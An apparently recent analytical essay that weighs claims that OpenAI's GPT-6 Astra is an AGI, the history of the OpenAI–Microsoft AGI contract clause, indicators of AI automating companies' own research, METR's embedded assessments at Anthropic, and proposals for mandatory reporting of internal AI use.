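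The main evidence for the claim was a set of test scores. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can solve unfamiliar problems, while the average human tester scored 48%. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability.

These results are impressive, but they provide little evidence about performance on "most economically valuable work", the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work, best matches that definition, but TechRepublic points out that the launch materials didn't include it. OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason for leaving it out.

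The ARC-AGI-3 score is also less decisive than it looks. Nvidia had recently scored 100% with Claude Opus 5 by adding sophisticated memory and tools, without which the model scored roughly 30%. A frontier AI system includes its tools, so Nvidia's result is an achievement by the system. But people built the tools that raised the score by about 70 points, so we can't infer from the score how well the model would handle an unfamiliar job for which nobody had built tools.

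Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI in a post on X and wrote that "AGI has arrived", without defining AGI. In the post, which Times of Oman quotes in full, he also said that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were "coming online next".

Huang had already declared AGI in March of that year, when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in late August, he called AGI a senseless goal and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that both declarations sound like sales pitches for Nvidia's chips. An AGI "for certain tasks" is also hard to reconcile with the three definitions, which all require a wide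 range of abilities.

Altman was slightly more cautious. In a TIME interview published on 26 August, he predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that it would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*). Within days he also called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). Altman has to raise very large sums for computing power, and promising AGI within months could help him do it.

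OpenAI had been running experiments with Astra since at least 20 July, so Altman and Brockman presumably both knew what it could do. Yet Altman described AGI as still to come, and eight days later Brockman said it was here. The simplest explanation is that they were using different definitions, though they may have been thinking of different models, or Altman may have changed his mind. Huxiu mentions a third OpenAI executive who put progress towards AGI at 80%.

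Many people outside OpenAI were unconvinced. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected responses from Australian specialists. TechSpot notes that Astra did worse than Claude in some areas. Huxiu objects that the model could invent a useful notation for one task but couldn't keep it for the next, and that its scores on the same questions could vary by 37 percentage points depending on the interface it used.

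Huxiu also objects that AI becomes much less capable when we demand reliability. It reports that a model can do 12-hour tasks alone if we accept a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks if we require 80%. The 12-hour figure matches METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison may describe an older model than Astra. Such a large drop still matters for any claim about AGI, because few employers would keep a worker who failed at half their tasks.

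The two figures also suggest that length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard for the model. It succeeds at 80% of 70-minute tasks and half of 12-hour tasks. If it made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, it would succeed at only about 10% of the 12-hour tasks, because they are a little over ten times as long and 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.1. The model can probably do some kinds of long task quite reliably and fails at others, as we would expect from a system with uneven abilities.

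Huxiu also argues that AGI can't have arrived because people still disagree about it. This is a poor argument, because people could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it was an AGI, just as the three definitions classify the imaginary researcher differently.

OpenAI's later statements have been more modest. In November, the company still described people as central to AI development. Altman's prediction runs until the end of 2026, but OpenAI could fulfil it just by calling an internal system an AGI.

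### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and got commercial rights only to its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison followed the clause through the companies' announcements and press reports until it disappeared.

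The original arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because Microsoft would then lose its rights to the new technology. It also left the board to apply the charter's definition, which is too vague to settle a dispute. Someone would have to decide which work counts as economically valuable, how much of it is "most", and whether a system outperforms people if it is faster but makes more mistakes.

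In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a more concrete requirement for AGI. A system would have to be able to generate the maximum total profits that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profits are measurable, but they are a poor indicator of general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. OpenAI could have reached the threshold with very popular products that were far from AGI. If it had instead built an automated researcher and kept it for internal use, the system would have earned nothing directly. Because the agreement required only the *ability* to generate the profits, someone would then have had to estimate how much the system could earn.

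In October 2025, the companies changed the process again. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer settle the matter by itself (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI counted models meant only for internal deployment or research as part of this research property, so the panel's decision could have ended Microsoft's rights to those models too.

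OpenAI also had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Suppose its revenue was $50 billion a year and Microsoft's share was a fifth. Verification a year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. A panel can be more impartial than either company, but it still needs a definition of AGI, and the announcement didn't include one. In February 2026, the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process for applying it hadn't changed.

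OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the idea two months later. Under the new terms, which OpenAI announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
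|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models through cloud services | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

When the companies needed terms they could both rely on, they replaced a judgement about AGI with a date and a sum of money. The end of the clause doesn't prove that the panel would have failed, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal that Microsoft hinted it might dispute.

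The clause also affects how to interpret OpenAI's statements about AGI. Before April 2026, a formal declaration could have started a dispute with Microsoft over billions of dollars, so OpenAI's silence was weak evidence about what it had built. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the "AGI era" without changing what OpenAI owed Microsoft or needing a panel to verify the claim.

A contract could avoid some of these problems by naming a more specific achievement. For example, two companies could agree that certain rights would end once an AI completed 90% of a set of month-long research projects without help, with an outside assessor choosing the projects and grading the results. The companies could still argue about whether the projects were representative, and the developer might train its models specifically for that kind of project. But the assessor could measure the result,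 and the companies wouldn't have to agree on whether the AI was an AGI.

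## Which signs of internal use would be good evidence of AGI, and who can see them?

A company with an AGI would probably use it heavily in its own research even while selling ordinary products, so the most useful evidence would come from inside the company. Anthropic similarly thinks that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that finding out requires direct evidence from the companies.

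Researchers have drawn up two lists of the evidence they would like. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes more than a dozen metrics, some for companies to track and others for governments or outside researchers. Cunningham and colleagues mainly want to know how fast a company's algorithms are improving, how much of the research AI contributes, and how the company divides its research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

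Five signs based on these lists could help to show whether a company has an AGI in METR's sense of matching experts at nearly all non-physical work:

| Sign | What an AGI would predict | What else could produce it | Latest known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute spent on running the company's own models | A high share that stays high | Wasteful agents, or models that think for longer | About 100-fold growth at OpenAI in the six months to July 2026 |
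| Spending on agents compared with researchers' pay | Agents cost more than staff, and the payroll stops growing | Expensive models, or heavy use on unimportant work | Roughly $600,000 a year for OpenAI's median researcher, at October's rate and list prices |
| How researchers spend their time | Almost no time on code, experiments or correcting agents | New tools or a reorganisation | No standard measure; OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks unaided in October |
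| Share of decisions left to AI | AI sets priorities, and people rarely have reason to overrule it | Hurried staff who approve whatever AI suggests | Planning was a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI in August |
| Progress when people step back | Little or no slowdown | Work that people had nearly finished | At Anthropic, AI couldn't yet do the most important parts of training alone in October |

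### Where the computing power goes

The 100-fold growth at OpenAI amounts to doubling every 27 days. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar pace in the value of the agent time that OpenAI's researchers use, measured at the prices customers pay.

However, we can't tell from the growth how large the share has become. A share can't exceed 100%, so one that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.01% of OpenAI's research compute, it reached 1%, but if it started at 0.1%, it reached 10% and would have reached 100% after three more months at the same pace. If OpenAI had AGI, we would expect the share to become high and stay high, because the company would want to run many copies for as long as they stayed useful. We would expect rapid growth from almost nothing with any tool that has just become good enough to use.

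A low share wouldn't rule out an AGI either, since the company might need most of its chips for experiments.

Outsiders can estimate how a company divides its compute between research and customers, though not how much of the research part goes to agents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025. In 2024, research's share was about 74%, based on Epoch AI's figures of $5 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. But OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so if these shares are right, its research compute grew about 2.7-fold even as research's share fell by a third. Someone who saw only one of these changes could wrongly conclude that OpenAI was losing interest in research or had found a remarkable new use for its chips.

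### People and machines in the budget

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also suggests tracking the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. This figure is fairly easy to collect, but it can mislead. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers, $2 billion on experiments and $100 million on running agents. If it triples only its spending on experiments the next year, the capital share rises from 68% to 86%, although AI does no more of the work than before.

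The ratio of spending on agents to spending on pay would be more informative, and in this example it stays at 10%. OpenAI included such a comparison in its November measurements. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is probably in the same range as many researchers' pay.

This doesn't mean that agents do as much useful work as the researchers. A company will pay for an agent that is worth its cost, even if the agent only helps a person work faster. With AGI, the company should also be able to stop replacing researchers who leave and still get as much research done. The ratio is therefore most useful alongside the number of researchers, another of the proposed metrics.

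### Time and decisions

If AI takes over the coding, researchers may spend the time they save checking its work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 5 hours reviewing it, and now spends 4 hours writing and 21 reviewing. The job has changed a lot, but it still takes 25 hours a week. With an AGI, the reviewing hours should fall too, unless the company kept checking work that no longer needed correcting.

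A company could therefore record how often its researchers' checks change anything and how long the checks take. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that outside groups could build time-tracking software to make such figures easier to collect. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as checking.

Decisions are harder to count than tasks. Anthropic's figure for work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, 26% in August, doesn't show who chose the work. A company could log its important decisions, such as starting a large training run or dropping a project, along with what AI recommended and what people did. It could also publish a list of what its AI systems may do without asking permission, which would take less effort.

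People might accept 95 of an AI system's 100 recommendations because its judgement is excellent or because they are too busy to read them. A company can help to distinguish these explanations by tracking both the share of important decisions AI makes and how often reviewers later find defects in its work. If both rise, the company is probably delegating too much, but if defects become rarer as AI's share grows, AI may be better at the job.

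A company might also leave decisions to people because it wants a person to be responsible for them, even if AI would decide better. To find out whether it would, the company could ask for the AI's recommendation before each decision, keep it sealed until the results were known, and then compare it with what people chose. This would extend Anthropic's test of research detours to more important decisions, without the bias of choosing only moments when people went wrong.

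### Taking people away

The best evidence would come from seeing whether research continues at the same pace without people. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth of their researchers. With the earlier one-third weight for labour and the same compute, the pace would fall to

0.1^(1/3) ≈ 0.46

of what it was. With the higher weight of 0.55, it would fall to about 0.28. If a company had AI that could fully replace the missing people, the pace would hardly change.

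A company could run a small trial instead of sending nine-tenths of its researchers home, which no company would do. It could randomly assign similar projects either to teams of people with AI or to AI alone, then compare how many improvements from each group reached the next large model. The trial would have to last several months because large models take a long time to train. An improvement that appears in March may result from decisions people made the previous autumn.

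Among outside groups, METR has come closest to answering this question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had no AGI in October, because METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. It isn't conclusive, because METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

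### Reading the signs together

Each sign could appear without AGI, but for different reasons. Enthusiasm for agents could raise the compute share without reducing the need for people, and a reorganisation could change how researchers spend their time without improving AI's decisions. For a company to show all five signs without having AGI, several such explanations would have to be true at once.

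Suppose we start with a 5% chance that a company has an AGI, and that each sign is four times as probable with an AGI as without one. One sign raises the chance to about 17%. Three signs raise it to 77% if their explanations other than AGI are independent, because the likelihood ratio is then 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. But some signs are related, as OpenAI's product launches were. Enthusiasm for agents could by itself raise the compute share, spending on agents and the number of agents running at once, and seeing all three might then leave the chance close to 17%. A trial without people would be much stronger evidence.

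The same signs could come from a narrow system that is good at AI research and little else. An AGI should be able to do most of the work of the company's lawyers, accountants and recruiters too. If a company left most of its research to AI but still needed people to correct nearly every contract the AI drafted, it would more likely have an automated researcher than an AGI.

OpenAI reports figures that allow a rough comparison between research and other work. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of its coding agent, Codex, grew 56-fold among active users in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Use grew fastest in research, but it also grew very quickly in the other departments, which isn't the pattern we would expect if the agents were useful only for AI research.

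But the departments started from different levels, so faster growth doesn't necessarily mean that researchers rely more on agents. The average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, which shows that they have switched from chatbots to agents, but not that agents do 85% of their work. About 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* notes that all these numbers come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

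A better comparison would use the share of ordinary tasks that agents finish unaided in each department, with experts in each field judging the results. Even then, a low share in the legal department might reflect worries about confidentiality or liability, so the company should also test the agents on old cases where nothing depends on the answer.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. All three frameworks include thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. These thresholds are meant to warn of danger, so a model could cross one without being an AGI.

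| Company | Threshold for AI research | Evidence it uses | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early warning when AI doubles the pace of progress | Internal measures of acceleration, tests and staff surveys | August 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | "High" if AI is like a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher; "Critical" if it fully automates AI research or makes a new generation of model possible in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | Coding and research tests, including past problems that delayed OpenAI's projects | August 2025: GPT-5 below "High" |
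| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost | Research engineering tasks | November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro below both levels |

The verdicts on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predate most of the rise in coding agents, so they are a poor guide to the companies' models in late 2026. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds fairly close to the assistant described in the company's "High" threshold, though an intern that often needs steering may not match a strong mid-career engineer. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. This is a good reason to doubt that the model could fully automate AI research.

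Anthropic's threshold has the advantage of depending on how AI affects the company's progress rather than on a test score, but the company has found this effect difficult to measure. For the verdict it reached in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its models had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this verdict, partly because the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

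Anthropic has also had to guess how much its staff's productivity gains speed up progress. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about a 40-fold uplift if staff were right to report a fourfold one. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that people working about 5 times as fast would be enough to double the pace, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times.

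The disagreement is about how much labour matters compared with compute. In the earlier formula, with compute fixed, Anthropic's figure of 40 implies a weight for labour of about 0.19, the AI Futures Project's 8 implies one-third, and Redwood Research's 5 implies 0.43. A true fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast with Anthropic's weight and 1.8 times as fast with Redwood Research's. The same staff answers could therefore put Anthropic well below its threshold or close to it, depending on the weight used.

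*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was that progress had accelerated by a factor of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97.

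In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best guess, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the guess was to 2.

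### Outsiders inside the companies

METR also made its own estimate of the pace at Anthropic. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR settled on roughly 2 for well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3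 or 3.

It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old pace without the additional help from AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. This is better evidence than a staff survey, but it is still a judgement about benchmark scores. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

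Readers can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its overall conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms. That evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, the first item on Cunningham and colleagues' list of requests.

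Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One of the most useful signs of internal use therefore remained unverified, even with outside reviewers involved. METR depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

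Redactions were a much smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions. They may be more willing to let outsiders describe their safeguards than the methods behind their progress, which rivals could copy.

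In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

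These arrangements give outsiders a much better view than they had a year earlier. But an assessor whose scope is limited to safeguards might never see the research budget. Participation was also voluntary, so a company hiding an AGI could decline, or agree to a scope that excluded the relevant model.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and companies can remove trade secrets from what they publish. These disclosures concern catastrophic risk, so a company could comply without revealing how much of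 its research is done by AI.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires developers to send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before putting one of their most capable models on the market. They need to publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to deal with the risks. The report may never be due for a model that stays inside the company. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing rules, including these two and New York's RAISE Act, either don't adequately cover internal use for AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

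Congress was considering three larger proposals in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but this wouldn't by itself reveal a model the company kept for internal use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would give officials the best chance of seeing internal use, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

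Eighteen months is a long time when the share of largely unsupervised work at Anthropic can rise from 1% to 26% in five.

### Should companies have to report?

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that companies use their most capable models internally first, so AI could take over much of their research before anyone outside knew. Voluntary disclosure has revealed a lot, but each company chooses its own measures and can stop reporting when the results become awkward. OpenAI thinks that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

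Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports from companies that are at the frontier of AI research or above some level of capability. To help show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, a company would report how it divides research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. To help show whether one has begun, it would report the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly its algorithms improve. To help show whether people still have control, it would report how it approves internal use of AI, where AI takes part in important decisions, and any incidents. Outside auditors could check the reports.

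One objection is that a detailed report would be valuable to spies, and that news of a large lead could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues worry that a country might threaten or attack a rival it expected to gain a decisive advantage from AI. This is a good reason to keep some reports confidential, but it is also a reason for a government to want to know about such a lead before its rivals do.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments could collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would protect individual companies, but they could hide an AGI. If four companies of equal size each used 20% of their research compute to run AI researchers, the average would be the same as if three used 5% and the fourth used 65%. Officials would need the separate figures to tell these cases apart.

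Trade secrets make it harder for companies to publish evidence than to report it to a regulator. A company reveals little about its methods by publishing the ratio of agent costs to staff pay, but rivals could learn what to work on from an estimate of how much each new algorithm helped. METR found that the evidence Anthropic redacted was more informative than most of the evidence that could be published. A regulator would therefore need access to the detailed evidence, and the public would have to rely partly on the regulator's judgement. Officials could abuse that access, for example by passing information to a favoured company, so the law would have to limit how they used the information.

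Companies could also manipulate the metrics. Suppose AI completes 26 of a company's 100 research tasks. If the company splits each of those 26 tasks into three smaller ones, AI completes 78 out of 152, or 51%, although the research is the same. A company raising money might prefer the higher figure, while one that wanted to avoid regulation could split the human tasks to lower it.

This is a reason not to attach penalties to a single percentage, but some evidence is still worth collecting. An auditor could pick finished projects at random, read the records, and ask the people involved what they contributed and what would have happened without them. A company could still mislead the auditor, but it would have to falsify the history of its projects, which is much harder than changing how it counts tasks.
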